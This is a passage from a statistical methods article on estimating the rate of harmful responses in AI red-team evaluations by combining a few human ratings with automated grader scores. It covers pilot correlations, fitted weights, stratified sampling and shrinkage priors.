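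Chaganty and colleagues estimated how much each source of error reduced the saving. When they treated the average of the two or three ratings on each item as a single noise-free rating and left the automatic scores unchanged, the saving rose from about 10% to between 30% and 41%. When they instead kept the noisy ratings and used the average rating as a perfect automatic score, the saving was 58% to 86%. That range is probably too high, since each average included the rating it was meant to predict. Even so, both the automatic scores and the instructions to raters could have been improved.

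A second rating of the same response is worth less than a rating of a new one, and how much less depends on the grader. Let σ_f² be the variance between items' average ratings, σ_a² the variance from disagreement about the same item, and ρ_f the correlation between the grader and the items' average ratings. If people give n ratings in total, k per item, and grading is free, the variance of the combined estimate is

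[k σ_f² (1 − ρ_f²) + σ_a²] / n.

With k = 1, this is the formula of Chaganty and colleagues. Only the first term grows with k, so one rating per item is best when ratings are the only cost.

With a good grader, collecting a second rating per item raises the variance less. For a fixed total number of ratings and a kappa of 0.49, moving from one rating per item to two raises the variance by 49% without a grader, but by only 16% with a grader that explains 80% of the differences between items. This is because the grader already accounts for most of the variation that rating more items would average out.

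Costs that arise once per rated item can reverse the answer and favor rating each item twice. Suppose someone has to translate each response before people rate it, and the translation costs as much as one rating. For the same money, two ratings per item then give 13% less variance than one with that same grader, but 12% more without a grader. Second ratings are also the only option once people have rated every response in a small set. Rating a small random part of the sample twice is always worthwhile, because it measures kappa, which shows how much a better grader could still save.

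### Sampling by grader score

Proportional stratified sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. The evaluator sorts all the responses by grader score, divides them into groups, and has people rate the same proportion of each group. The estimate is the mean of the groups' average human ratings, weighted by group size. This method needs no correction and no fitted weight, so an error in the estimated correlation can't distort the result, although the evaluator still needs a rough correlation to decide how many ratings to buy.

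For a yes-or-no grader, the two methods are nearly the same. In the running example, 12.5% of responses are flagged, so about 36 of the 291 human ratings would go to flagged responses and 255 to unflagged ones. The rated items then have the same flagged rate as the whole graded sample, which leaves no chance imbalance to correct, and the correction λ [F̄(N) − F̄(n)] is zero apart from rounding. The remaining variance comes from differences within the flagged and unflagged groups, which is the share 1 − ρ² that the grader doesn't explain. The variance ratio is 0.57 with either method.

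Correction can help a little more when the grader gives numerical scores, because scores still vary within each group. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much more. They used three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They hid the human ratings, let each method reveal a quarter of them, and compared its estimate with the average over the full set. They measured error as mean squared error, which equals the variance when an estimate is unbiased.

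On the preference data, correction without score groups reduced the error by 5% to 38%, depending on the dataset and grader. Sampling from ten score groups, without any correction, reduced it by 7% to 38%. Similar ranges would be expected if both methods use the same information. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items, the gain from grouping disappeared, which confirms that it came from the scores. The gains were larger on the question-answering data. For one system, sampling from ten groups reduced the error by about 66% compared with simple random sampling, as much as a linear correction would with a correlation of 0.81.

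Once the ten groups were in place, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1.00% to 5.27% of the error. That gain assumed the best weight for each group, which Liu and colleagues calculated from all the human ratings. An evaluator has to fit the weights to the few ratings in each group, and when Liu and colleagues did so on the preference data, the error rose by 3% to 9%. Sharing one weight across groups and shrinking it toward zero avoided most of the harm but left almost no gain. Methods that allow a curved relation between scores and ratings did no better.

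Having people rate a larger share of some groups than others can save more, as it did for flagged items in the running example, but the evaluator has to know where the grader errs. Liu and colleagues tried setting the shares from the grader's confidence, and the results on the 19 question-answering systems ranged from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader gave one group of answers scores close to 1, though people accepted only 77% of them. Because the rule relied on the grader's confidence, it cut that group from 25 human ratings to 5.

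The corresponding danger in red-teaming comes from a large group of responses that the grader labels harmless with high confidence. In the running example, the unflagged group contains a fifth of all harmful responses. If people rated very few responses from that group, a handful of harmful ones that the grader missed would greatly change the estimate. Proportional sampling is the safer default unless the evaluator has good evidence about the grader's errors in each group.

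Correction remains useful when score groups are coarse or absent. An evaluator who plans only 100 ratings can't fill many groups. One of the preference datasets already had four task categories, so ten score groups per category would have meant 40 groups, 30 of them with only two ratings each. Using five per category gave a lower error. With few groups, a correction can use more of the grader's information, and a single weight shared by all the groups is easier to fit than a separate weight for each.

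In the other main case, people rated a random sample before anyone ran the grader. It is then too late to balance the sample by score, but the correction can still recover most of the benefit. For a yes-or-no grader, the evaluator can instead average the human ratings of flagged and unflagged items separately, then weight the two averages by the shares of flagged and unflagged items in the full set. This gives exactly the same estimate as the correction with a weight fitted to those ratings.

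## What does a small pilot get wrong, and what does the error cost?

Evaluators usually measure the correlation for a particular evaluation with a pilot sample. People rate m items, the grader scores the same items, and the evaluator calculates ρ from the pairs before buying the remaining ratings. Because human ratings are expensive, m tends to be small. In engineering, Stanley and colleagues say the budget often allows a pilot of no more than 5 to 20 runs of the accurate model.

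### The sampling error of a correlation

A correlation calculated from a few items is noisy, and its error is lopsided because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Statisticians usually handle this with a transformation due to Ronald Fisher, which replaces the observed correlation r with

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

For Gaussian (bell-curve) data, z is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(m − 3), whatever the true correlation. To get a 95% interval, the evaluator computes z ± 1.96/√(m − 3) and converts both ends back into correlations. An observed correlation of 0.68 gives z = 0.829. With 10 pilot items the standard error is 0.378, so the interval runs from 0.09 to 1.57 in z, or from 0.09 to 0.92 as a correlation.

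| Pilot items | 95% interval for ρ, Gaussian data | Variance ratio at the two ends | 95% interval for ρ, running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 to 0.92 | 1.00 to 0.18 | – |
| 50 | 0.50 to 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.47 | 0.48 to 0.81 |

With 10 items, the evaluator cannot tell a grader that saves nothing from one that would cut the variance by four fifths.

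The last column is wider because red-team ratings are not Gaussian. For two yes-or-no verdicts with the running example's error rates, the large-sample standard error of the correlation is about 1.16/√m, compared with 0.54/√m for Gaussian data with the same correlation. A pilot of 200 yes-or-no pairs therefore estimates the correlation only about as precisely as 43 Gaussian pairs would, and Fisher's interval for 200 items is much too narrow.

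The observed correlation depends almost entirely on a few responses. Among 200 responses, the evaluator can expect 20 to be harmful, and can expect the grader to catch 16 of those and wrongly flag 9 harmless ones. If the grader happened to catch 13 harmful responses instead of 16, the observed correlation would drop from 0.68 to 0.58. The other 171 responses, which both the grader and the rater consider harmless, hardly affect the result.

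It can be hard to tell from a scatter plot whether the Gaussian theory will hold. Stanley and colleagues tested the theory on simulations of a sounding rocket's flight, plotting a crude model's results against an accurate one's. The plots for terminal velocity and maximum acceleration were both visibly non-Gaussian, yet the spread of sample correlations stayed fairly close to the theory for terminal velocity and differed greatly from it for maximum acceleration.

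### Pilots with no harmful responses

If 10% of responses are harmful, a pilot of 10 contains no harmful response 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The human ratings then have a standard deviation of zero, so the correlation is undefined. It is also undefined when the grader flags nothing. In the running example, at least one of these happens in 40% of pilots of 10.

Another 30% of such pilots contain at least one harmful response and no disagreement between the grader and the rater, so the observed correlation is exactly 1. Only the remaining 30% give a correlation below 1. A correlation of 1 is more dangerous than a missing one, because the allocation formula divides by 1 − ρ² and would allocate the whole budget to the grader. Fisher's transformation does not help, since z is then infinite.

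At this rate, a pilot of 50 gives an undefined correlation only about 0.6% of the time and a correlation of exactly 1 about 3% of the time. But if only 1% of responses are harmful, a pilot of 50 contains no harmful responses 61% of the time, and a pilot of 200 contains none 13% of the time. Getting the chance of having none below 5% takes 299 ratings, which is nearly the entire budget in the running example.

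### Weight, allocation and expected precision

An evaluator uses the pilot correlation to set the weight, divide the budget, and predict how precise the result will be. How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on which of these three it affects.

For the weight, completing the square in the variance formula gives

variance = lowest variance + (1/n − 1/N) σ_F² (λ − λ*)².

The loss grows with the square of the error in the weight. As a share of the reduction that the best weight would achieve, a fixed weight λ keeps

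1 − (λ/λ* − 1)².

A weight 20% above or below λ* keeps 96% of the variance reduction, and one 50% off keeps 75%. Any fixed weight between 0 and 2λ* lowers the variance for the same number of human ratings. In the running example, that range is 0 to 1.23, or about 0.02 to 1.21 if the same budget must also cover the grader calls.

Overestimating the correlation does little harm when the grader is good. If the standard deviations are right and the true correlation is 0.68, even a pilot estimate of 1 makes the weight only 1.47 times too large, which keeps 78% of the variance reduction. A weak grader's correlation can easily be overestimated by more than a factor of two, which makes the result worse than using the human ratings alone. At a harmful-response rate of 1%, the running example's correlation is 0.32, so any pilot estimate above 0.64 has this effect.

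Errors in the allocation raise the variance less than errors in the weight, because the variance changes little near the best split. Suppose the pilot estimates a correlation of 0.3 when the true value is 0.68. The formula then gives 10 graded items per human rating instead of 29. With the right weight, this allocation raises the variance ratio only from 0.57 to 0.59. With the right allocation but the weight implied by 0.3, the ratio rises to 0.71. The table repeats the calculation for other pilot estimates, treating the standard deviations as known and leaving out the cost of the pilot.

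| Pilot reading | Variance ratio the evaluator expects | Actual ratio, allocation wrong | Actual ratio, weight wrong | Actual ratio, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.68 (correct) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The allocation matters mainly when the pilot's estimated correlation is close to 1. The formula gives 222 graded items per human rating at an estimate of 0.99 and 707 at 0.999. Using 707 would raise the variance ratio to 0.92 even with the right weight. Capping the number of graded items per human rating, for example at 100, would avoid this with almost no loss of precision.

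The largest errors are in the second column. An evaluator whose pilot correlation is 0.9 expects a variance ratio of 0.22 and gets 0.63. The estimate is still good, and better than one from human ratings alone. But its standard error is 1.4 points instead of the expected 0.8, so a study designed to detect a small difference between two models may be very unlikely to detect it. If the pilot correlation is 0.3, the evaluator expects too little from the grader. They expect to save 7% and may decide that the grader isn't worth using, although it would have saved 28% even with the wrong weight and allocation.

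### A measure of lost efficiency

Stanley and colleagues use one number to measure how much a wrong weight and a wrong allocation together increase the variance. They divide the variance under the settings chosen with the pilot by the lowest variance possible on the same budget, then take the natural logarithm. Both variances are calculated with the true correlation. The number is zero when the pilot leads to the best settings and positive otherwise.

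With a pilot estimate of 0.3, the loss is ln(0.72/0.57) ≈ 0.24. Variance is inversely proportional to the budget, so the evaluator would need e^0.24 ≈ 1.27 times as much money to make up for it. With a pilot estimate of 0.9, the loss is 0.10, and the evaluator would need 11% more money. The budget cancels out of the ratio, so a given pilot error wastes the same proportion of any budget.

The measure isn't symmetric. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the pilot estimate is 0.68, the loss is only about 0.15, less than in the opposite case. But the variance ratio is then 1.08, compared with a best achievable 0.93, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the grader. With Gaussian data, about one in twelve 10-item pilots would give an estimate that high for a grader that weak. A relative measure doesn't show whether using the grader was worse than ignoring it, so it should be reported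 with the variance ratio.

Stanley and colleagues measured how much each pilot estimate contributes to the loss of efficiency. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the variation in an outcome among inputs that vary together. They simulated two Gaussian sources with 100 different true correlations between 0.01 and 0.99. On average, the estimated correlation accounted for 74% of the variation in lost efficiency, the standard deviation of the costly source for 17%, and that of the cheap source for 9%. One reason is that the best allocation does not depend on the standard deviations. The weight depends on them only through their ratio, which is easier to estimate from shared items than either one separately.

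The division is probably less clear for red-team ratings. Thousands of grader calls determine σ_F almost exactly, but σ_Y, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no human rating, follows from the harmful-response rate. The same few harmful responses in the pilot determine both the estimated rate and the estimated correlation, so errors in σ_Y and the correlation can reinforce each other. For example, if a pilot of 50 happens to contain 3 harmful responses instead of 5, the estimate of σ_Y is 0.24 instead of 0.30.

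In the rocket simulations, Stanley and colleagues drew 2,000 pilots of 5 runs each and used each pilot to set the weight and the allocation for estimating 16 quantities. For terminal velocity, the resulting combination was on average no more precise than the accurate model alone on the same budget. Adjusting the pilot's correlation before using it restored a gain in precision.

### Does fitting the weight always help?

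The evaluator has to use the pilot to set the allocation, but can wait until the end to fit the weight to all n human ratings, as PPI++ does. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive this weight as the slope from a least-squares regression of human ratings on grader scores for the paired items. If the grader is useless, the slope should be near zero and the estimate should fall back to the average human rating. On this basis, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

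*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu et al., 2026) showed that this holds only in the limit of many human ratings. With few ratings, the fitted slope for a useless grader is not exactly zero, so the correction, which should be zero, adds noise to the estimate.

For Gaussian data the size of the penalty follows from the quadratic loss above. Suppose that the grader has scored so many items that its mean and variance are known. With a fitted weight λ̂, the variance is

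σ_Y² (1 − ρ²)/n + (σ_F²/n) × (average of (λ̂ − λ*)²).

This step requires the fitted weight to be independent of the sample averages it multiplies. Gaussian data have that property, because the sample covariance is independent of the sample means. Mani and colleagues calculate the weight by dividing the sample covariance by the known σ_F², and its average squared error is then (σ_Y²/σ_F²)(1 + ρ²)/(n − 1). Substituting this and dividing by σ_Y²/n, the variance of human ratings alone, gives

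1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

The result is below 1 when 1 + ρ² is less than (n − 1)ρ², which rearranges to

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2).

Mani and colleagues note that the threshold matches a result that Lavenberg and Welch published in 1981 for control variates in simulation. In that setting, the slope uses the variance of F among the paired items. The variance ratio, (1 − ρ²)(n − 2)/(n − 3), is a different expression but drops below 1 at exactly the same correlation.

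A common precaution is cross-fitting. The evaluator splits the human ratings in half, fits the weight on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two estimates. No rating then influences the weight applied to it, which keeps the estimate unbiased for any kind of data. But each weight is fitted on only n/2 ratings, so the Gaussian threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Human ratings | Lowest useful correlation, weight fitted to all ratings | Lowest useful correlation, cross-fitting |
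|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 291 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

By these figures, a fitted weight is a minor risk for anyone with a few hundred ratings. Mani and colleagues call the requirement "not necessarily an onerous" one. They object to the word "always" because a developer who believes it might add any grader, assuming it can't hurt.

### Fitted weights when harm is rare

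Yes-or-no data need more ratings than the Gaussian thresholds suggest. Mani and colleagues derived an exact variance formula for cross-fitted PPI++ that holds for almost any distribution. For a yes-or-no grader, the formula requires the share of items flagged, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and the share of unflagged items that are truly negative. They used it to map which method has the lowest variance. No method was best throughout an illustrative range of plausible graders with 20 human labels, but PPI++ was with 50.

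The running example is harder than the cases in that range. With its error rates and free grading, cross-fitted PPI++ needs at least 32 human ratings to beat human ratings alone, according to the exact formula. The Gaussian rule gives a minimum of 10. At 50 ratings, the variance ratio is 0.82, compared with 0.54 for the best weight. Up to nearly 80 ratings, a weight fixed at 1 would do better than the fitted weight because it doesn't vary, even though it is 62% too large. At 290 ratings, the ratio with the fitted weight is 0.59.

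Most of this penalty is avoidable when the grader gives yes-or-no verdicts. Averaging the human ratings of flagged and unflagged items separately also uses a fitted weight, but it divides the covariance by the variance of F among the paired items instead of by its known variance. With 50 ratings, this change brings the variance ratio to 0.60. The sample covariance varies with the number of flagged items in the rated sample, and dividing by the variance in the same sample removes most of that fluctuation. The method fails only if the rated sample contains no flagged items, which happens 7% of the time with 20 ratings and about 0.1% of the time with 50.

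Mani and colleagues also found a higher threshold than the Gaussian one in experiments on two datasets from the PPI++ paper, one built on predictions from the protein model AlphaFold and one on images of galaxies. For each sample size, they drew 50,000 samples and compared the estimates with the average over the full dataset. The AlphaFold predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, for which the Gaussian rule requires 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting. PPI++ beat the labels alone only from 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting. For the galaxies, it did so from 6 labels, or 12 with cross-fitting. When Mani and colleagues made the AlphaFold predictions noisier, some versions were worse than the labels alone at first and better later, while others only narrowed the gap at sample sizes below 50 labels.

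### Intervals that are too narrow

Fitting the weight and calculating the estimate from the same ratings gave a lower error than cross-fitting in most of these tests, but it also gives a small bias and a standard error that is too low.

Mani and colleagues give an exact expression for the bias when the weight uses the known variance of F. In the running example the bias is −0.46/n, or −2.3 percentage points with 20 ratings and −0.16 points with 291. The estimate is too low on average because the weight varies with the correction. A sample with unusually many flagged harmful responses has a large covariance, which gives the downward correction a large weight, while a sample with unusually few has a small covariance, which gives the upward correction a small weight. Underestimating is the wrong kind of error for an evaluation meant to find harm. Averaging flagged and unflagged items separately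 avoids this bias as long as people have rated some of each.

The understated standard error is the more general problem. The usual formula treats the fitted weight as if it had been fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues proved that the reported variance is then always below that of human ratings alone, even when the true variance is above it. With a useless grader and 20 ratings with Gaussian data, adding the grader raises the true variance by about 5%, but the formula gives a variance that is on average 5% lower, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the output.

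On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, intervals from the single-sample version of PPI++ contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from cross-fitting or from the labels alone. When Mani and colleagues added noise to lower the correlation to 0.48, both versions of PPI++ produced wider intervals. The cross-fitting intervals then contained the true value as often as intervals from the labels alone, but the single-sample intervals still did so less often. For Gaussian data with a correlation of 0.68, the true variance exceeds the reported variance by about a third with 20 ratings, but by only 2% with 291.

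Lee and Kim describe a related problem, in which developers train the grader on the same human labels that they later use to correct it. They propose either splitting the sample or adjusting the variance formula. A developer who fine-tunes a grader on red-team ratings and then reuses those ratings in the estimate needs one of these fixes.

### Why a power analysis found little loss

Chen and colleagues found more reassuring results for fitted weights. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. In simulations with 20 to 100 human labels and Gaussian data, replacing the best weight with a fitted one changed power by at most about 3 percentage points. In a larger example with a correlation of 0.7, they needed 102 labels instead of the usual 197. Power was 80.4% with the fitted weight and 81.1% with the best one.

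The two papers agree once we account for their different settings. Chen and colleagues tested correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With 20 labels the Gaussian threshold is 0.24, so every grader they tried was good enough to help. Mani and colleagues concentrated on weaker graders, smaller samples and yes-or-no labels.

Power is also not very sensitive to lost precision in small samples. With 20 labels and a correlation of 0.5, fitting the weight raises the variance ratio from 0.75 to 0.82, which loses about a quarter of the grader's benefit. At the effect size Chen and colleagues used, 0.2 standard deviations, those variances imply that power drops only from about 18% to 17%, compared with 15% for human labels alone. Every method has low power with 20 labels, so the differences between methods look small.

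Other simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that small samples cause problems even when the weight is right. For yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 30% and a grader that was correct 95% of the time, their formula overstated the power by roughly 10% at 20 labels. They attribute this mainly to unstable estimates of the standard error. With strongly skewed data, the formula was off by up to 0.14. Ratings of rare harms are also strongly skewed, so the formula may be too optimistic for them even at sample sizes where it works well for Gaussian data.

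The more serious risk in the table of pilot readings is that the pilot overestimates the grader's correlation with human ratings, which makes the study too small. When Chen and colleagues planned simulated studies with too high a correlation, the studies fell short of their target power. An overestimate of 0.2 reduces power much more when the correlation is high. If an evaluator plans for 80% power with a correlation of 0.5 and the truth is 0.3, the actual power is about 72%. If the evaluator plans with 0.9 and the truth is 0.7, it is about 40%. This is because the number of ratings needed depends on 1 − ρ², which is a fifth larger than planned in the first case and nearly three times as large in the second.

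Chen and colleagues therefore recommend planning with a low estimate of the correlation. This is safe but can be expensive when the pilot is small. After a pilot of 50 with an observed correlation of 0.68, the lower end of Fisher's interval is 0.50. If the true correlation is 0.68, planning with 0.50 means buying 40% more human ratings than the study needs. The wider interval for yes-or-no ratings has a lower end of 0.23, and planning with that value means buying almost as many ratings as without a grader.

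## Does shrinking the correlation toward a prior help?

An evaluator who distrusts the correlation from a small pilot can move it part of the way toward a value chosen beforehand. This shrinkage biases the estimate but reduces its variance, and the reduction can outweigh the bias.

### Trading bias for steadiness

Suppose the evaluator keeps a share k of the weight fitted to the pilot and takes the rest from a prior value:

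shrunk weight = k × pilot weight + (1 − k) × prior weight.

Let V be the variance of the pilot weight and B the error in the prior weight. The average squared error of the shrunk weight is then

k²V + (1 − k)²B².

With k = 1 this is V. Lowering k reduces the first term and increases the second. The best value is k = B²/(B² + V), but a rougher choice often works well enough. For example, k = 1/2 beats the raw pilot weight as long as the prior is off by less than about 1.7 of the pilot's standard errors.

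Shrinking the correlation toward a prior biases the weight λ but not the final estimate of the harmful-response rate. The correction λ [F̄(N) − F̄(n)] averages zero for any weight that is independent of the main sample, and a shrunk weight is independent if the prior and the pilot both come from other items. A bad prior can therefore only make the estimate less precise, though a very bad one may make it less precise than using the human ratings alone.

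The table applies this to the running example. The evaluator estimates the weight from a separate pilot by dividing the pilot's covariance by the known variance of the grader's scores. Automated grading is free. Each entry is the share of the best possible variance reduction that the evaluator achieves on average. The last two columns use the best k, which the evaluator has to guess in practice.

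| Pilot items | Raw pilot weight | Shrunk toward zero | Shrunk toward a prior weight that is 30% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | 49% | 92% |
| 20 | 49% | 66% | 92% |
| 50 | 80% | 83% | 94% |
| 200 | 95% | 95% | 97% |

With a 10-item pilot, using the raw weight is slightly worse than using no grader. Shrinking the weight toward zero recovers half of the possible gain, and shrinking it toward a roughly correct prior recovers nearly all of it. The pilot contributes almost nothing in that last case, since the best k is 0.08 and the prior weight alone would keep 91% of the possible gain. By 200 items, shrinkage hardly matters. It also matters less at 50 items if the evaluator divides by the variance of the grader's scores within the pilot, because the raw weight then keeps about 88%.

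### A worked example on Fisher's scale

The evaluator can choose k with Bayes' rule. The prior for the correlation is stated as a normal distribution on Fisher's scale, where the pilot's error is also roughly normal. The evaluator then averages the prior's mean and the pilot's estimate on that scale, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance).

Suppose earlier evaluations suggest a correlation of 0.68, which is 0.829 on Fisher's scale, and the evaluator centers the prior there with a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale. The prior then puts about 95% probability on correlations between 0.24 and 0.89. The prior's precision is 1/0.09 ≈ 11.1. A Gaussian pilot of m items has a precision of m − 3, so the prior carries about as much information as a pilot of 14 items.

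A pilot of 10 now gives a correlation of 0.30, or 0.310 on Fisher's scale, with a precision of 7. The posterior mean is

(11.1 × 0.829 + 7 × 0.310) / (11.1 + 7) ≈ 0.63,

which converts back to a correlation of about 0.56. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.80.

Whether shrinking the pilot's correlation from 0.30 to 0.56 helps depends on the true correlation. If the true correlation is 0.68, using 0.56 instead of 0.30 for both the weight and the allocation lowers the variance ratio from 0.72 to 0.59. If it is 0.30, as the pilot estimated, shrinking raises the ratio by less, from 0.93 to 1.00. Over many pilots of 10, this prior reduces the average squared error on Fisher's scale whenever the true correlation is between 0.26 and 0.88.

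The evaluator can also check whether the pilot is consistent with the prior. The pilot correlation of 0.30 differs from the prior mean by 0.52 on Fisher's scale. That difference has an expected standard deviation of √(0.09 + 1/7) ≈ 0.48, so the result is unsurprising. A pilot correlation below about −0.14 would be more than two standard deviations from the prior mean and a good reason to doubt the prior.

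Each pair of yes-or-no ratings contains less information about the correlation, so the prior should get more weight. With the running example's error rates, the same prior carries as much information as about 50 yes-or-no items, so a pilot of 10 should count for only about a sixth of the result. Fisher's scale also fails when the pilot correlation is undefined or exactly 1, which happens in about 70% of 10-item pilots in the running example.

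A simple remedy is to express the prior as imaginary items and add them to the pilot's counts. At the running example's rates, fifty items would be 4 harmful and flagged, 1 harmful but missed, 2.25 harmless but flagged, and 42.75 harmless and unflagged. Suppose the pilot has one harmful response, which the grader flagged, and nine harmless ones, which it did not. The raw correlation is 1, but the combined counts give 0.73. If the pilot instead has no harmful responses and no flags, the combined counts give 0.69, close to the prior correlation.

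### Which prior?

Ignoring the grader amounts to using a prior that the correlation is certainly zero. Mani and colleagues recommend stating a range of plausible grader quality and picking the method that does best across that range. They warn that their analysis cannot identify the best method without such an assumption.

Zero is the most cautious centre for a prior. Shrinking toward it moves the estimate closer to the average human rating, which protects against a useless grader but gives up much of the variance reduction from a good one. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with the same standard deviation of 0.3, and a pilot of 10 gives exactly the right correlation of 0.68. The posterior is then 0.31, and the variance ratio rises from 0.57 to 0.71.

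The correlation from the previous version of the evaluation is usually more informative. A correlation measured on 291 yes-or-no ratings has a standard error of about 0.13 on Fisher's scale. Using 0.13 as the prior's standard deviation would assume that the correlation has not changed since then, but a new grader or a new tested model can change it. A standard deviation of 0.3 allows for both the sampling error and real changes with a standard deviation of about 0.27.

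Averaging over similar evaluations helps because the spread between them indicates how wide the prior should be. For the four graders whose errors Wan and colleagues counted, the average correlation, calculated on Fisher's scale and converted back, is 0.63, and the standard deviation on that scale is 0.38. As a prior for an untried grader, this is equivalent to about 10 Gaussian pilot items. But four values give a poor estimate of a spread. Without OpenAI Moderation, the standard deviation falls to 0.15 and the prior would be equivalent to 46 items, which is far too narrow if the next grader resembles OpenAI Moderation. The evaluations must also have similar harmful-response rates, since the same grader's correlation falls when harm is rarer. Where the rates differ, it is better to average the graders' error rates and calculate the correlation from those.

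The best evidence on borrowing from similar evaluations comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026). They studied whether language models answer election questions differently when told the user's race or party. Each of their 72 tasks compared one model's answers to 186 questions under two descriptions of the user. People rated how similar the answers were for 40 of the questions in each task, and a language model scored all 186.

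For each task, Emmenegger and colleagues used the other 71 tasks to fit an increasing curve that converts the grader's score into an expected human rating, then applied the usual correction with the converted scores. Because they had human ratings for only part of each task, they measured errors with GPT-5 mini in place of the human raters and GPT-4o mini as the grader. Using the curve from the other tasks gave lower errors and narrower intervals than PPI++. Fitting a further weight within each task, instead of fixing it at 1, barely changed the error but made the intervals contain the true value less often.

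They also proved that a straight-line conversion learned from other tasks cannot improve on PPI++ in large samples, since stretching or shifting the scores leaves the correlation unchanged. This result covers yes-or-no graders, because any conversion of their two values is a straight line. But the proof assumes that the evaluator knows the best weight, and a small sample gives only a noisy estimate of it, so a conversion could still help there. For the running example's grader, the curve would consist of two numbers, the shares of flagged and unflagged responses that people call harmful, and their difference is the weight λ. If the final weight is fixed at 1, the method takes λ from the other tasks, as in the last column of the first table.

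A bell-curve prior pulls the pilot's value by the same proportion even when the two disagree badly. A prior with heavier tails pulls by a smaller proportion when the disagreement is large. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) uses heavier-tailed priors in a related method, where the prior is on the quality of the grader's predictions. The method improves on standard PPI when the observed quality is likely under the prior, and reverts to standard PPI when it is very unlikely.

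### Preparing for the worst case

Stanley and colleagues assume only that the correlation is positive, so they don't have to choose a centre for the prior. Their four-step "data-driven minimax" adjustment is designed to find the correction that does the least harm in the worst plausible case.

1. Calculate the pilot correlation r and a confidence interval for ρ. The lower end is the true correlation at which a reading above r would have probability α/2, and the upper end is the one at which a reading below r would have that probability.
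2. Choose a family of adjustments. Stanley and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, g(r) = exp(θ₀r + θ₁) / [1 + exp(θ₀r + θ₁)], which turns any reading into a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each pair of values θ₀ and θ₁, and each true correlation in the interval, calculate the expected loss. The loss is the same logarithmic measure of lost efficiency as before, averaged over all the pilots of that size that might have occurred.
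4. Find the highest expected loss in the interval for each curve, and pick the curve for which this is lowest. Apply it to r and use the result for both the weight and the allocation.

α sets how cautious the method is. A small α gives a wide interval, so the curve must account for correlations that the pilot makes unlikely. Stanley and colleagues choose α numerically before seeing the pilot. They get 0.253 in one test and 0.285 in the other, which correspond to intervals of about 75% and 72%, much narrower than the usual 95%. In the worked example, where the pilot of 10 gives a correlation of 0.30, a 75% interval ends at about 0.63. The method would therefore not account for the true value of 0.68, which an evaluator with good records would consider the most likely one.

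The first test used two Gaussian sources. Each sample from the less accurate source used a tenth as much of the budget as a sample from the accurate one. With up to 15 pilot items, the adjusted correlation had a lower expected loss than the raw one at every positive true correlation. With larger pilots, its expected loss was higher at some correlations but still lower on average, until the average advantage disappeared at around 75 items.

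The second test used the 2,000 five-run pilots from NASA's rocket simulations, whose outputs are not Gaussian. The faster model used 1.3% as much compute as the accurate one. Variance reduction here means the variance of the estimate from the accurate model alone divided by the variance of the combined estimate. The adjustment increased this ratio for all 16 quantities, by 8.6% on average. An evaluator with a budget of 300 units would need about 26 more units to get the same improvement without the adjustment.

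For terminal velocity, they also showed that the improvement came from raising low and negative correlations, which removed a long tail of very imprecise estimates. The adjustment lowered correlations near 0.5 very slightly and left higher ones almost unchanged. Negative correlations are common in pilots this small. With 5 Gaussian items and a true correlation of 0.5, about one pilot in six gives one. Both tests compare the adjusted correlation with the raw one, so it is unclear how much of the benefit an evaluator could get just by replacing negative correlations with zero.

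Stanley and colleagues have implemented the method only for two positively correlated sources, and have not tested it on human ratings and automated graders. Its confidence interval and expected losses also rely on Gaussian theory. That theory described the pilot correlations for maximum acceleration badly, and there the adjustment still helped, but less than predicted.

Yes-or-no ratings would be a harder test than the rocket data. The method cannot adjust a pilot correlation that is undefined. If the pilot correlation is exactly 1, the S-shaped curve returns a value below 1, so the allocation formula still works. But the adjustment may be much too small, because a pilot correlation of 1 is near certainty under Gaussian theory.

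### Shrinking the weight toward zero

An evaluator can also shrink the weight without going through the correlation. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, borrow the idea from ridge regression, which penalises large slopes. They add a constant α to the denominator of the fitted weight:

λ̂ = Cov(Y, F) / (Var(F) + α).

This α is unrelated to the α in the minimax method. When it is zero, the weight equals the PPI++ weight. As it grows, the weight shrinks toward zero and the estimate moves toward the average human rating.

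When the weight comes from an independent pilot and grading is free, the best constant is σ_F² V/λ*², where V is again the variance of the fitted weight. In the running example with a pilot of 50, the constant is 0.022 and reduces the weight by 17%. Eyre and Madras derive a formula that gives a constant about 15 times as large in this case. The difference comes from an extra term in their variance formula, 2 E[F]² Var(λ̂), which should cancel because the same weight multiplies both grader averages and these have the same expected value. Their experiments do not depend on the formula, because Eyre and Madras choose α by cross-validation on the labelled items.

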